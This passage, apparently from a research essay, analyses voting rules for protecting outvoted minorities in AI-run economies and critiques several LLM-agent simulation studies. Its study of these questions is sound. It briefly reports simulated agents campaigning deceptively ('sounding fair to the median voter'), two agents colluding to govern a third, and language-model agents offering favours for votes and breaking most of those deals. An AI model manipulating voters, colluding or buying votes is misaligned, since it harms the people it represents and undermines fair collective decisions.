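Volume raises a different problem because it depends on how the designer describes the policies. Suppose a principal divides its time between two activities, and two agents each benefit from a different one. Max-quantile splits the time equally. Suppose the designer then lists the first activity twice, as "pick apples in the morning" and "pick apples in the afternoon", although neither agent cares about the difference. The policies now form a triangle instead of a line. If the second activity gets a share $v$ of the time, the second agent ranks the policy above $1-(1-v)^2$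 of the triangle, and the first agent ranks it above $(1-v)^2$. Max-quantile picks the policy where these fractions are equal, at $v \approx 0.29$, so the change in wording cuts the second agent's share of the time from 50 to 29 per cent.

In the tax economy, the designer could describe each policy by the revenue it raises per agent instead of by its rate. The possible policies are the same, but low rates now take up more of the range because the first few points of tax raise the most money. Max-quantile then picks a rate of 0.15 instead of 0.25. Its choice doesn't depend on the scale of utility, but it does depend on the scale the designer chooses for policies.

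### Later extensions

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) extends the proportional veto to an unlimited number of options and lets the designer explicitly choose a probability distribution over them. A group can block an option if all its members prefer a sufficiently probable set of other options. The algorithm for finding a winner draws a sample of options, then has randomly chosen voters, one at a time, strike the remaining option they like least until only one is left. The number of draws depends on the accuracy the designer wants and doesn't grow with the population.

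The experiment used 100 language-model personas as voters and 100 political statements written from the personas' points of view. Each rule chose a winner using only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers then scored each winner by how much slack it took before no group among all 100 voters could block it, so 0 is the best score. On abortion, the veto rule averaged 0.0008, the Borda count 0.0075 and plurality 0.0865. A statement picked at random scored 0.0609, and plurality did worse than random on all six topics. The score is based on the veto core, so the veto rule was bound to do well, but the ranking of the other rules is informative.

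A language model that wrote its own compromise also scored well until the researchers made all the voters conservative. On abortion, its score then worsened to 0.2775 when it was given only the topic, and was still 0.1065 when it was given descriptions of the voters. The veto rule stayed at 0.0013. A principal that drafts compromises from its own idea of the average person may fail an electorate that doesn't match that idea.

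A single winner may not be enough if the principal can't carry it out, for instance because the limit on policy changes rules it out for now. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, extend the veto to a complete ranking, with weaker protection further down the list. They found that protecting a group against each option separately isn't enough, because a group that can keep any one of several disliked options away from the top may still see several of them fill the top places together. They therefore also limit how many jointly opposed options can appear near the top, and give an efficient way to compute such a ranking.

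None of these extensions settles which distribution over options is fair. Chooi and colleagues give the example of a language model that writes a neutral statement 99 per cent of the time and insults a minority the rest of the time. Even a very small minority can block the insult, because it prefers nearly everything else the model writes. If the model wrote mostly insults, the same minority would not have enough vetoes to block them. They conclude that the distribution has to be broadly acceptable to the voters, which means the voters have to agree on it before they can vote.

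## Protecting minorities over repeated votes

A floor or a veto limits what a majority can do in one vote, but the agents vote again after every round. Repetition alone can protect minorities if the sides keep changing, because the losers of one vote can then win the next. If all five agents in the tax economy chose between two objectives by tossing coins, each would be on the losing side about 31 per cent of the time, and a particular agent would lose all ten votes in only about one in 110,000 runs of ten. Repetition does not protect a *persistent minority*, which has the same members on the losing side round after round and so would lose all ten votes every time.

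### How one result shapes the next vote

Because wealth carries over between rounds in the framework of Zhang and colleagues, the result of one vote can change how agents vote in the next, which sometimes breaks up a majority. The utilitarian objective U beats the egalitarian objective E by three votes to two only because C slightly prefers U, with a utility of 1.50 under U and 1.47 under E. If F spends its untaxed income on better tools and its value of $a$ rises from 10 to 11, there is more income to redistribute, and C's utility under E would be 1.51. C then votes for E, and E wins the next vote.

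Growing wealth can also hold a majority together. If C also buys tools and its $a$ rises from 3 to 3.5, C gets 1.75 under U and 1.62 under E, so it still votes with D and F. A and B then keep losing to opponents who earn more each round.

*Perpetual Voting* (2021) warns that when a majority dictates every decision, dissatisfied voters may drop out. If A stopped voting, the result would be only a tie even if C changed sides.

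### Elections in the LLM Economist

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a persistent minority in a group of only three agents. Each simulated worker has a skill drawn from US census data and a written persona, such as an entrepreneur who resents high taxes or a teacher who wants the rich to pay more. The workers choose how many hours to work, a planner sets the income tax, and the simulation returns the revenue to the workers in equal shares. The workers and the planner run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Without elections, the planner maximises the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income, so poor workers count for more.

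In the runs with elections, the workers vote at the end of each tax year, and the majority decides who sets the taxes next. A tax year lasts 128 steps, about as long as the workers need to adjust to new rates. Before the vote, each candidate publishes its reasoning and a tax schedule. In one sample platform, the candidate promises lower middle rates and a larger rebate for research so that company founders will support it and teachers won't object. The candidate adds that the plan protects its own money for reinvestment "while sounding fair to the median voter".

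In the three-agent run, two workers kept electing each other as planner. Their utilities stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower. Because the planner always came from the same majority, the turnover did not help the third worker.

In the 100-agent run, the planner changed almost every tax year. Social welfare jumped when the winning planner had an exceptionally good tax schedule and drifted when the winner had a poor one. Karten and colleagues discuss only total welfare for this run, so it doesn't show whether some workers kept losing.

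These are two illustrative runs on one small model, and the choice of model affects the results. In a test of planners, Llama reached 90 per cent of the maximum welfare and GPT-4o reached 98.2 per cent.

The votes may not have caused all of the 25 per cent gap, either. Workers in the three-agent run lose utility when the taxes don't suit their persona, and Karten and colleagues set this penalty so that a mismatch of one bracket halves a worker's utility. A worker who was dissatisfied half the time would therefore be about 25 per cent worse off on the same income. The three workers may also have had different skills. Running the same three workers under an unelected planner would separate these causes, but the researchers report no such run.

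They write that majority exploitation and leader turnover emerged "without any hard-coded voting rules". Taken literally, this contradicts their method, because the program calls a vote at fixed intervals and the majority decides. They are right that nobody told the two workers to support each other, but when three agents vote by majority, any two can always govern the third.

Their claim that voting raises welfare has less support. In the abstract, they write that the planner improves on the taxes from Saez's formula and that voting adds to the gains. But the Saez taxes scored higher than the planner's in both of the paper's comparisons, though the researchers calculated them starting from the planner's schedule. With seven tax brackets, welfare was 93 per cent higher under the planner than under US federal rates, and 114 per cent higher under the Saez taxes. The text gives no number that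 compares the same economy with and without elections. Elections also allow more planners to be tried, so a fair test would compare them with replacing an unelected planner at random just as often.

### Elected leaders in two later studies

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares groups with and without elections. In its simulation, AgentElect, a group harvests a shared resource over six cycles. What remains after each harvest grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a maximum, and the simulation ends if the group nearly exhausts the resource. Groups usually have eight agents. When they hold elections, four agents are candidates with personas that range from altruistic to competitive, and the other four vote. The winner's plan guides the group, but every agent decides privately how much to take.

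Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more than groups without a leader. They also harvested 16.7 per cent more than groups with a fixed leader, but that figure averages over four kinds of leader, including a competitive kind under which groups usually ruined the resource almost immediately. These are the results for eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful:

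| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Equality (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, average of four kinds | 167 | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

Elections helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out, since competitive candidates often received no votes. A permanent prosocial leader did better than elected ones here, though not in every setting. With 20 agents on GPT-4.1, groups with a fixed prosocial leader harvested 173 on average, while groups that elected a leader from a fairly selfish set of candidates harvested 207.

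The 55.4 per cent gain may not be due to elections alone, because the groups also differed in their agents' personas. The leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral agents, while half the agents in an eight-agent group with elections had a candidate's persona.

AgentElect also provides little evidence about persistent minorities. All the voters had neutral personas, so no group of voters had separate interests that a majority could override. The low equality scores don't show that a majority exploited anyone. In groups with one candidate of each kind, altruists took 4.7 units per cycle and competitive agents took 11.5, so some agents had less because they chose to take less.

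Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, looked at how often agents replace a leader. In each round, five agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among them. Every five rounds, the agents hold a plurality vote to elect a manager, who can punish or reward the others. The incumbent can run again and vote for itself. Groups that mixed different language models replaced the incumbent in 4 of 48 elections, while groups running on a single model did so in none of 27.

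The agents who did not support the incumbent split their votes among the challengers. With five voters, an incumbent can win with two votes if the other three go to three different rivals. A run-off between the top two candidates would prevent this.

Seyedin and colleagues suggest that a group may need a mix of models to govern itself well, but four replacements are too few to show that. If a replacement were equally likely in every election, there would be about a 16 per cent chance that all four fell in the mixed groups. All four replacements passed the manager's post between Grok and Claude. The mixed groups may also have had little reason to change managers, because their agents contributed to the pool at least 99 per cent of the time. Turnover was high among the two workers who governed the third and low in groups where nearly everyone cooperated, so an assessor shouldn't use it to measure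 minority protection.

### Taking turns in proportion to numbers

Unlike the voting rules in these systems, *perpetual voting*, which Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, takes account of who lost earlier votes. Voters mark the options they approve of in each round, and the rule uses the record of past decisions but no information about future ones. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes a minimum standard called simple proportionality, under which every option should win in proportion to its number of supporters if preferences never change and each voter approves of one option.

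Suppose again that C opposes taxes on principle, so in each of ten rounds C, D and F vote for U while A and B vote for E. Simple majority voting gives U all ten wins, but simple proportionality requires six for U and four for E.

One way to protect minorities uses a method that the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. A voter who has been on the winning side $w$ times so far has a weight of $1/(w+1)$, and the option with the greater total weight wins. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that Thiele's rule and a similar one by Edvard Phragmén do very well by standards of proportional representation.

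| Round | Weight for U (C, D and F) | Weight for E (A and B) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | U |
| 2 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | E |
| 3 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | U |
| 4 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Tie; U by coin toss |
| 5 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | E |

The next five rounds divide in the same way, so U wins six rounds and E wins four. A and B never lose more than two rounds in a row. Lackner also wanted a rule to limit such "dry spells", so that each voter regularly gets a satisfying result. *Perpetual Voting* found that only a few of the rules that look at past decisions are proportional, even in sequences as simple as this one. *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting* identifies two rules with strong guarantees.

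Taking turns helps A and B, but it sacrifices a lot of utility to do so. The table shows each agent's total utility over ten rounds, assuming nobody's skill changes.

| | A | B | C | D | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U in every round | 5.00 | 10.00 | 15.00 | 20.00 | 50.00 | 100.0 |
| U six times, E four times | 7.57 | 11.22 | 14.88 | 18.53 | 40.45 | 92.7 |
| Tax of 0.16 in every round | 8.90 | 12.43 | 15.96 | 19.49 | 40.66 | 97.4 |

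All five agents do better under a steady tax of 16 per cent than when they alternate between no tax and 43 per cent. The loss of total utility grows with the square of the tax rate, so four rounds of a high tax lose more than ten rounds of a low one. Taking turns makes more sense when there is no middle option. When there is one, a designer should put it on the ballot and use a rule that tends to find compromises, such as the proportional veto.

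Some decisions are also too dangerous to make by taking turns. If two apple pickers want to strip the orchard, a single turn is enough for them to destroy it permanently. *Perpetual Voting* describes it as especially undesirable for the same people to keep losing when nobody holds extreme views, which is also when giving everyone a turn is safest.

Thiele's weights also reward dishonest voting. Suppose U has won the first round and the next question is whether to repair a bridge, which all five agents want. If everyone votes honestly, the repair counts as a win for all of them, and the next contest between U and E is a tie. If A votes against the repair, it still passes, but A keeps its full weight and E wins the next contest by 1.5 to 1. If B also votes against it, the repair fails by 2 to 1.5, although everyone wanted it.

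A majority that controls the agenda can use the weights against the minority. After U's first win, the majority can hold two votes on questions that everybody agrees on. The weights in the next contest are then 0.75 for U and 0.67 for E, so U wins a round that should have gone to A and B. Lackner's condition of *independence of uncontroversial decisions* forbids this by requiring that unanimous rounds leave other rounds unaffected. If a designer chose not to count unanimous rounds, F could vote against a measure it likes so that the round is not unanimous. One such vote would be enough for U to win the next contest by 1.17 to 1.

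The basic model also has the same voters in every election. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) considers artificial delegates that stand in for absent voters.

### Saving votes for what matters

Proportional turns treat every round as equally important, but a minority may care a lot about one decision and hardly at all about the next. Under *storable votes*, each voter has a stock of votes to cast as it likes over a series of decisions between two options.

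If each of the five agents has ten votes to spend over ten rounds, C, D and F have 30 between them and A and B have 20. If the majority spends three votes in every round, A and B can win five rounds by spending four votes in each, which is more than their proportional share of four rounds. But if the majority sees the minority's votes before casting its own, it can win every round. Even if the minority spends all 20 votes, the majority needs only one more vote than the minority in each of the ten rounds, or 30 in total.

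The minority's power therefore depends on surprise, so a designer has to keep ballots secret until everyone has voted and stop the majority from pooling information. These measures may not be enough if all the agents run on the same language model and can predict one another's choices. Whoever sets the agenda can also delay the question A and B care about most until they have used up their votes.

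Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2017), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, studied how voters would use such a system when some decisions matter more to them than others. The majority can usually outvote the minority, so the minority wins only when it cares strongly and the majority does not. Total welfare then falls little, and may rise, because the majority gives up the decisions that matter least to it. In the paper's laboratory experiments, minorities won about as often as the theory predicted, and their payoffs relative to the majority's also matched the prediction.

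Giving each voter a single bonus vote may be enough to provide minorities with modest protection, at little loss to the majority. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) estimated the effect of one such vote using voters' own reports of how strongly they felt. A minority with particularly intense preferences would have a 15 to 30 per cent chance of winning at least one of the contests. When it did, there would be an 85 to 95 per cent chance that total welfare would rise.

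*Cumulative voting*, a related system, may also keep outvoted agents from giving up. Each voter has as many votes as there are seats to fill and can put them all on one candidate. Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021), in *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation*, predicted that this would raise the minority's share of seats and its turnout relative to the majority's. Their laboratory experiment, in which voting had a cost, strongly supported the prediction. An AI-run economy could use this system if the agents elected a council to choose the objective.

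### Paying more for each extra vote

*Quadratic voting*, which the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl helped to develop, charges an agent more for each additional vote on the same question. Casting $v$ votes costs $v^2$ credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. An agent that buys votes until the next one is no longer worth its price therefore casts a number roughly in proportion to how much it cares about the question.

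If each agent has 100 credits for ten rounds and C, D and F spend theirs evenly, those three together cast about 9.5 votes per round. A and B can win four rounds by each spending 25 credits per round, which gives them ten votes together. If they spread their credits over five rounds, they would have only 8.9 votes in each, which isn't enough to win.

Credits that agents can spend only on votes give everyone the same budget. If agents pay with coins instead, quadratic voting protects whoever has the most coins at stake. In a vote between U and the Nash objective (N), agents A, B and C together gain 0.88 from N, while D and F lose 1.37. If each agent buys votes in proportion to its stake, U wins with only two supporters, one of whom is the richest agent. U's supporters also have more at stake in a vote between U and E, so A and B would keep losing every round.

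Collusion is a serious weakness of quadratic voting because agents get more votes from the same credits by splitting them. F alone gets ten votes for 100 credits, but if F, C and D each spend a third of those credits on F's side, they cast about 17 votes. An agent can gain the same advantage by copying itself. Ten accounts with one vote each use 10 credits instead of 100, so quadratic voting needs reliable identity checks.

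Language-model agents already make offers of this kind. In Seyedin and colleagues' experiment, five of the six models privately offered favours in exchange for votes when the manager's post came with a salary. Both sides kept their word in only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace from start to finish. Vote buying would be a greater danger in an economy where agents could write enforceable contracts.

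Small groups also give agents a reason to misreport how much they care. If F expects C and D to win without its help, it can save its credits for another round. If all three reason this way, A and B can win a round that matters far more to F than to them.

### Limits on how fast rules can change

A designer can also keep the voting rule and limit how much the policy may change in each round. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, the planner can move each tax rate by at most 20 points a year. They set this limit to avoid unrealistic jumps and unstable results, but it also gives a minority time to respond. It does less for a minority that is already badly off, because two workers who have the taxes they want can keep a third at a disadvantage without changing them.

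Suppose the tax starts at the egalitarian rate of 0.43 and can move by at most 0.1 per round, while C still opposes taxes on principle. C, D and F win every vote. Without the limit, the tax would fall to zero at once. The limit delays this until the fifth round and raises A's total over ten rounds from 5.00 to 6.52.

The same limit also slows redress. If the tax starts at zero and E wins five rounds in a row, A gets 5.09 over those rounds instead of 5.71. A persistent minority that finally wins may lose again before five rounds have passed.

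The limit therefore works badly with taking turns. When U wins six rounds and E wins four in the order given by Thiele's rule, each win for E raises the tax from zero to 0.1, and the next win for U cancels the increase. A gets 6.06 over ten rounds, so the limit removes more than half of what A gained from taking turns. The starting tax matters more to A than the share of votes it wins. If the tax starts at 0.43 instead, the same votes under the same limit give A 10.41.

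Limits can also change how agents vote, sometimes in the minority's favour. If C goes back to voting for its own interests and the tax starts at zero, a win for U now keeps it at zero and a win for E raises it to only 0.1. C votes for E with A and B, because a tax of 0.1 gives it 1.58 instead of 1.50. After another win for E, the tax reaches 0.2, C's favourite rate, and from then on it stays between 0.1 and 0.3. The vote between two extreme objectives has become a series of small steps towards the median, and at a tax of 0.2 A gets 0.96 instead of 0.50. This result depends on C being self-interested and looking only one round ahead.

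A designer who wants to slow exploitation without slowing redress could make the limit one-sided, letting the principal raise the lowest utility as fast as it likes but lower it only gradually. With C opposed to taxes again, a tax that starts at zero and the same six-to-four sequence of wins, A gets 10.40 over ten rounds. F gets 32.22, compared with 40.45 from taking turns without any limit. F is also a minority of one, and under a one-sided limit its taxes can rise at once but take several rounds to come back down.

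## Testing a simulated society for minority protection

An assessor can work out on paper what each safeguard does in an economy with five agents and one tax, but in a larger economy has to run the simulation and measure what happens to the agents who lose votes. The assessor's conclusion depends heavily on choices made before the first run, starting with who counts as the minority.

### Naming the minority

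An assessor who picks the minority after seeing the results can nearly always find a group that did well, or one that did badly. The assessor therefore has to list the minority's members before the simulation is run.

It helps to list minority members both by preference and by label, such as district or occupation. For the first list, the assessor computes every agent's induced preferences and picks out the agents who would lose a straight majority vote, such as A and B in the vote between U and E. A list based on ballots would omit any member who voted tactically. An assessor who looks only at preferences can miss a rule that harms one district whatever its residents want, and one who looks only at labels can miss a conflict among people who share a label. If some members change sides between rounds, the assessor should keep tracking the original group as well as the new one.

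### Choosing the measures

For each agent, the assessor can calculate the best and worst utility it could get from any policy open to the principal, and see how far up that range the actual result lies:

$$s_i = \frac{u_i - u_i^{\min}}{u_i^{\max} - u_i^{\min}}.$$

A score of 0 means the agent got its worst policy, and 1 means it got its best. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its score, which helps when nobody knows how to compare A's utility with F's. But the score doesn't show which agents are poor, and it treats a small range of utilities like a large one. Between a tax of 0 and 3/7, C's utility varies by only 0.13, so C can score 0 even when its loss is small.

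The lowest utility in the economy shows how the poorest agent is doing, if the agents' utilities are comparable. It does not show how an outvoted minority is doing when that minority is not poor.

The assessor can also compare the minority's share of wins with its share of votes, leaving out rounds in which everyone agreed. When C opposes taxes and the agents use Thiele's weights, A and B have 40 per cent of the votes and win four rounds out of ten, which looks proportional. If the tax starts at zero and can move by only 0.1 per round, they still win four rounds, but A's score over the ten rounds drops from 0.40 to 0.16.

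Combining such measures into one number can hide how the worst off fare. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) score a small society of six language-model agents who gather resources under written rules. The score adds 0.5 times productivity to 0.3 times the survival rate and subtracts 0.2 times the amount of conflict. They describe the survival term as a concern for the worst off. But every ten turns the program removes the agent who has contributed least, for a total of four removals, so two agents survived under three of the four sets of rules tested. The survival term added exactly 0.100 each time. The best rules scored 0.556 and a generic instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and the whole difference came from productivity.

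Reporting separate figures avoids this problem. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) reports total welfare and a measure of proportional fairness side by side, so readers can see when a rule improves one by reducing the other. *Optimal Voting* (2026) looks for the best scoring rules under several welfare functions, whereas much of the earlier work considered only the utilitarian one.

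### An audit of the tax economy

Suppose a designer must choose between two strategy-proof ways to set the weight on total utility. The plain median leads to a tax of 0.20, and evenly spaced phantoms lead to about 0.15. The table gives each agent's score over tax rates from 0 to 3/7, with three other rates for comparison.

| | t = 0 | t = 0.15 (phantoms) | t = 0.20 (median) | t = 0.22 (Nash) | t = 0.43 |
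|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.23 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Lowest utility (always A's) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.14 |

F has the lowest score under the median, at 0.51, and A has the lowest under the phantoms, at 0.57. An assessor who wants to maximize the lowest score would therefore recommend the phantoms. But A has the lowest absolute utility under both rules, with 0.96 under the median and 0.87 under the phantoms, so an assessor who wants to maximize the lowest utility would recommend the median.

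Both recommendations follow from the same five utilities, so the assessor has to justify the choice of measure. If a unit of utility means about the same to A as to F and the aim is to prevent poverty, the lowest utility is the better measure. If the utilities aren't comparable, or the aim is to stop any group from losing nearly everything it could have had, the score makes more sense.

The score also depends on which policies count as possible. If the law capped the tax at 0.30, F's worst outcome would be 3.29 instead of 2.61. F would then have the lowest score under both rules, 0.32 with the median and 0.49 with the phantoms. The assessor should fix the range of possible policies before the run and check whether another reasonable range changes the verdict.

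Suppose A and F live in the same district and the assessor looks only at the district's average score. The average is 0.50 both with no tax and with a tax of 43 per cent, even though the tax moves A from its worst outcome to its best and F from its best to its worst. The list by preference would show both changes.

### Changing only the voting rule

To find out what a voting rule does, the assessor reruns the economy with a different rule and keeps everything else the same, including the options, the starting policy, the limit on changes and the number of rounds. Without a comparison run, it is hard to interpret a gap such as the third worker's 25 per cent shortfall in the simulation by Karten and colleagues.

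Comparing voting rules is harder when they use different ballots, as the Borda count needs rankings and the median needs numbers. The assessor can collect each agent's utilities once and derive every kind of ballot from them. Using the same utilities for every rule isolates the effect of how votes are counted. A thorough test also lets the agents learn afresh under each rule, to capture how they adapt to it.

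The assessor should first check that the principal sets the right tax for each objective. In the tax economy, a competent principal sets a tax of 0 when told to maximise U, 0.22 for N and 0.43 for E. If it sets 0.30 for all three, a comparison of voting rules would show no difference because the principal's tax doesn't depend on the objective chosen.

Chance also affects the results. If the two runs in each pair use the same random seed, both rules are tested with the same agents and the same luck with the apple trees. Suppose the difference in the minority's score between two rules still varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.15. Ten pairs would then give the average difference only to within about 0.11 either way at 95 per cent confidence, and getting within 0.05 would take nearly forty pairs. As with guaranteed minimums, the assessor should also look at individual runs,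 because an average can hide the ones in which the minority did badly.

Learning agents may also settle into different patterns depending on where they start. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that several studies, including that of Zheng and colleagues, never test whether a different starting point would change the result. Rawat also finds these methods very sensitive to their settings. Tuning the principal for one voting rule and reusing those settings for the others favours that rule, so every rule should get the same amount of tuning. Runs used to select a rule also shouldn't count in its assessment. Kumar and colleagues report ten runs for their best rules, but two of these come from the search that found the rules.

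An assessor who uses language-model agents needs to test several models as well as many seeds. Akkil and colleagues changed only the model between four of their towns, and in two of them every agent died. *Shachi* (2025) describes a suitable set-up, though without voting, in which a tax economy of 100 agents runs for 240 simulated months with each of several widely used models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that such simulations are sensitive to the wording of prompts, so the assessor should vary the wording too. If a rule protects the minority with one model but not with another, the assessor should report that the protection depends on the model.

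### Adding liars and copies

The next step is to let agents misreport. In a small economy, the assessor can try every possible false ballot for each agent. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) does this for language-model voters under plurality, the Borda count and approval voting, and also records what a false ballot does to everyone else. If $\hat a$ is the winner with the submitted ballot and $a^{\text{sinc}}$ the winner with an honest one, the change is

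$$\Delta W = W(\hat a) - W(a^{\text{sinc}}),$$

where $W$ is the average utility of all voters according to their true rankings.

Whether a lie harms society again depends on how the assessor measures utility. When A lies under elimination, the winner changes from U to N, and A's score rises from 0 to 0.76. Average utility drops from 2.00 to 1.90 on the benchmark's measure, which derives utility from rankings. If each agent instead gets two points for its first choice and one for its second, the average rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The assessor should therefore report the effect on the minority separately and not treat every successful lie as a failure.

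To test the effect of copies, suppose an owner registers two extra agents that vote but take no part in the economy. The phantoms are then evenly spaced for seven voters instead of five.

| Rule | No copies | Two copies of A | Two copies of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain median | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Evenly spaced phantoms | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Copies move the tax less under the phantoms than under the median. Two copies of F lower A's score to 0 under the median but only to 0.37 under the phantoms. A designer who chose the median because it gave A the higher utility might reconsider if identity checks are weak.

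### Comparisons of voting rules so far

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have rerun one AI-run economy with only the voting rule changed and measured how the minority fared. The bus-fare study by Yan and colleagues compared three rules, but no agent lived under the result. Faulkner and colleagues varied the kind of leadership but always used plurality for elections. *AgentCity* (2026) notes that GEDI, a 2024 comparison of voting rules for language-model agents, found Condorcet-style rules better than plurality at bringing out minority preferences. It also notes that GEDI used only sincere agents on fixed test questions, with no economic stakes and no repetition.

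The closest experiment, *Democracy on Rugged Landscapes* (Nunley, 2026), simulated 100 citizens who share 25 yes-or-no laws and differ in 25 fixed personal traits. In each round, the citizens vote on the four possible combinations of two randomly chosen laws. How a law affects a citizen depends on other laws and on that citizen's traits. Nunley varied the number of these dependencies and ran nine voting rules 1,000 times in each setting, giving every rule the same table of utilities.

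No rule produced the highest average welfare in every setting. With few connections, adding up the citizens' utilities did best. As connections increased, the best rule became a scoring rule flatter than the Borda count, then the Borda count, and finally a rule that adds up scores and holds a run-off between the top two. The Borda count and the flatter rule also gave the most equal results in nearly every setting, while plurality and letting a randomly drawn voter decide gave unequal ones. A designer therefore can't pick a rule from such a study without knowing how complicated the economy is.

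Nunley measures equality by the variance of welfare among citizens, which can be low even when a small minority is badly off. If 99 citizens have 10 units each and one has nothing, the variance is about 1. If half have 8.5 units and half have 11.5, it is 2.25, so the first society counts as more equal.

The citizens also voted honestly, and their traits never changed. When Nunley had them elect representatives instead, the representatives' motives could matter more than the voting rule. In one fairly complex setting, average welfare under the best rule was 3.45 with candidates who served their constituents and 2.04 with candidates who served themselves. With purely selfish candidates, no rule was consistently better than the others. So a test that varies only the voting rule can miss a larger problem with whoever writes the options.

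### Voting agents in two city budgets

*Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2025) lets agents learn under different voting rules, though the agents share out a city budget and have no principal. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects the city should fund. The study simulates two real votes: one in Aarau, Switzerland, with 1,703 voters, 33 projects and 50,000 francs, and one in Toulouse, France, with 1,494 voters, 30 projects and a million euros. Each voter is a separate learning agent with ten tokens to distribute in Aarau or seven in Toulouse.

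An agent earned a reward when a project it had voted for won and served a cause it cared about, such as welfare or culture. The reward rose with the project's cost and the number of tokens. The researchers had no direct record of what people cared about, so they made the assumption, which they call crude, that voters favour every cause served by any project they voted for.

They tested two rules. The greedy rule repeatedly funds the most popular project that the remaining budget can cover. The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, and supporters of a project pool their parts to pay for it. In Aarau each part is about 29 francs, so a group of 50 voters can pay for a project costing up to roughly 1,470 francs even if nobody else wants it, but the rule doesn't guarantee them a more expensive one.

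In the next table, satisfaction is the percentage of winning projects that a voter voted for. A lower Gini index again means a more equal result.

| City and rule | Lowest, real voters | Lowest, trained agents | Average, real voters | Average, trained agents | Gini, real voters | Gini, trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarau, equal shares | 0 | 5.3 | 16.9 | 31.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Aarau, greedy | 0 | 0 | 27.8 | 36.7 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
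| Toulouse, equal shares | 0 | 8.7 | 9.9 | 23.6 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Toulouse, greedy | 0 | 5.3 | 14.6 | 25.0 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Among the trained agents, equal shares did better for the least satisfied voter, while the greedy rule did better on average. With the real ballots, at least one voter got nothing under either rule. The agents improved on this mainly by moving tokens to cheaper projects. Adams and colleagues conclude that cheaper projects are a way to reach a fair compromise.

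For voters whose projects have little support, the improvement may be an illusion. The study measures satisfaction by the ballot the agent finally cast, so a minority that gives up on its own projects can look well represented. Suppose a resident of Aarau wants only a public herb garden, which has few other supporters. If she votes for it and it loses, her satisfaction is 0. Her satisfaction rises if she learns to vote for a children's disco that was going to win anyway, even though the herb garden still isn't built. The reward requires the disco to serve some cause she favours, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

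Rescoring the trained agents' winning projects against the original ballots would show how much of the gain is real, and the researchers have published the data and code needed to do this. The assessor should also track a specific group, such as voters whose original projects all had few supporters, because neither the lowest individual score nor the average across all voters shows how a minority fares.

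Equal shares may leave part of the budget unspent. Another of the study's measures divides the price of each winning project among the people who voted for it, so the average per voter can't exceed the budget divided by the number of voters. In Toulouse this average dropped from 667 euros to 502 under equal shares, which suggests that about a quarter of the budget went unspent. These numbers need checking, though, because the Aarau figure for trained agents under equal shares is 31.2 francs, and the budget allows at most 29.4.

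### Whether people would behave like the agents

Even a careful test describes only the simulated society. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed social simulations built on language models and found that most of the field still does a poor job of validation, which means showing that a model matches what it is meant to represent. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that the individual agents and the mechanisms have to match as well as the overall outcome.

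For testing minority protection, the accuracy of individual agents matters most. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) compared the ballots of language-model voters with those of the real people they represented. Individual choices matched 84.5 per cent of the time in two-way US elections, but only 5.7 per cent in the actual Aarau vote. The winning projects matched far better, at about 70 per cent on average under equal shares and a similar proportional rule. Majumdar and colleagues see this as good news, since fair rules seem to compensate for the errors of AI voters. For minority protection, the result is more worrying, because a simulation can pick mostly the right projects while getting wrong who wanted them. The models tested are old, and newer ones may do better.

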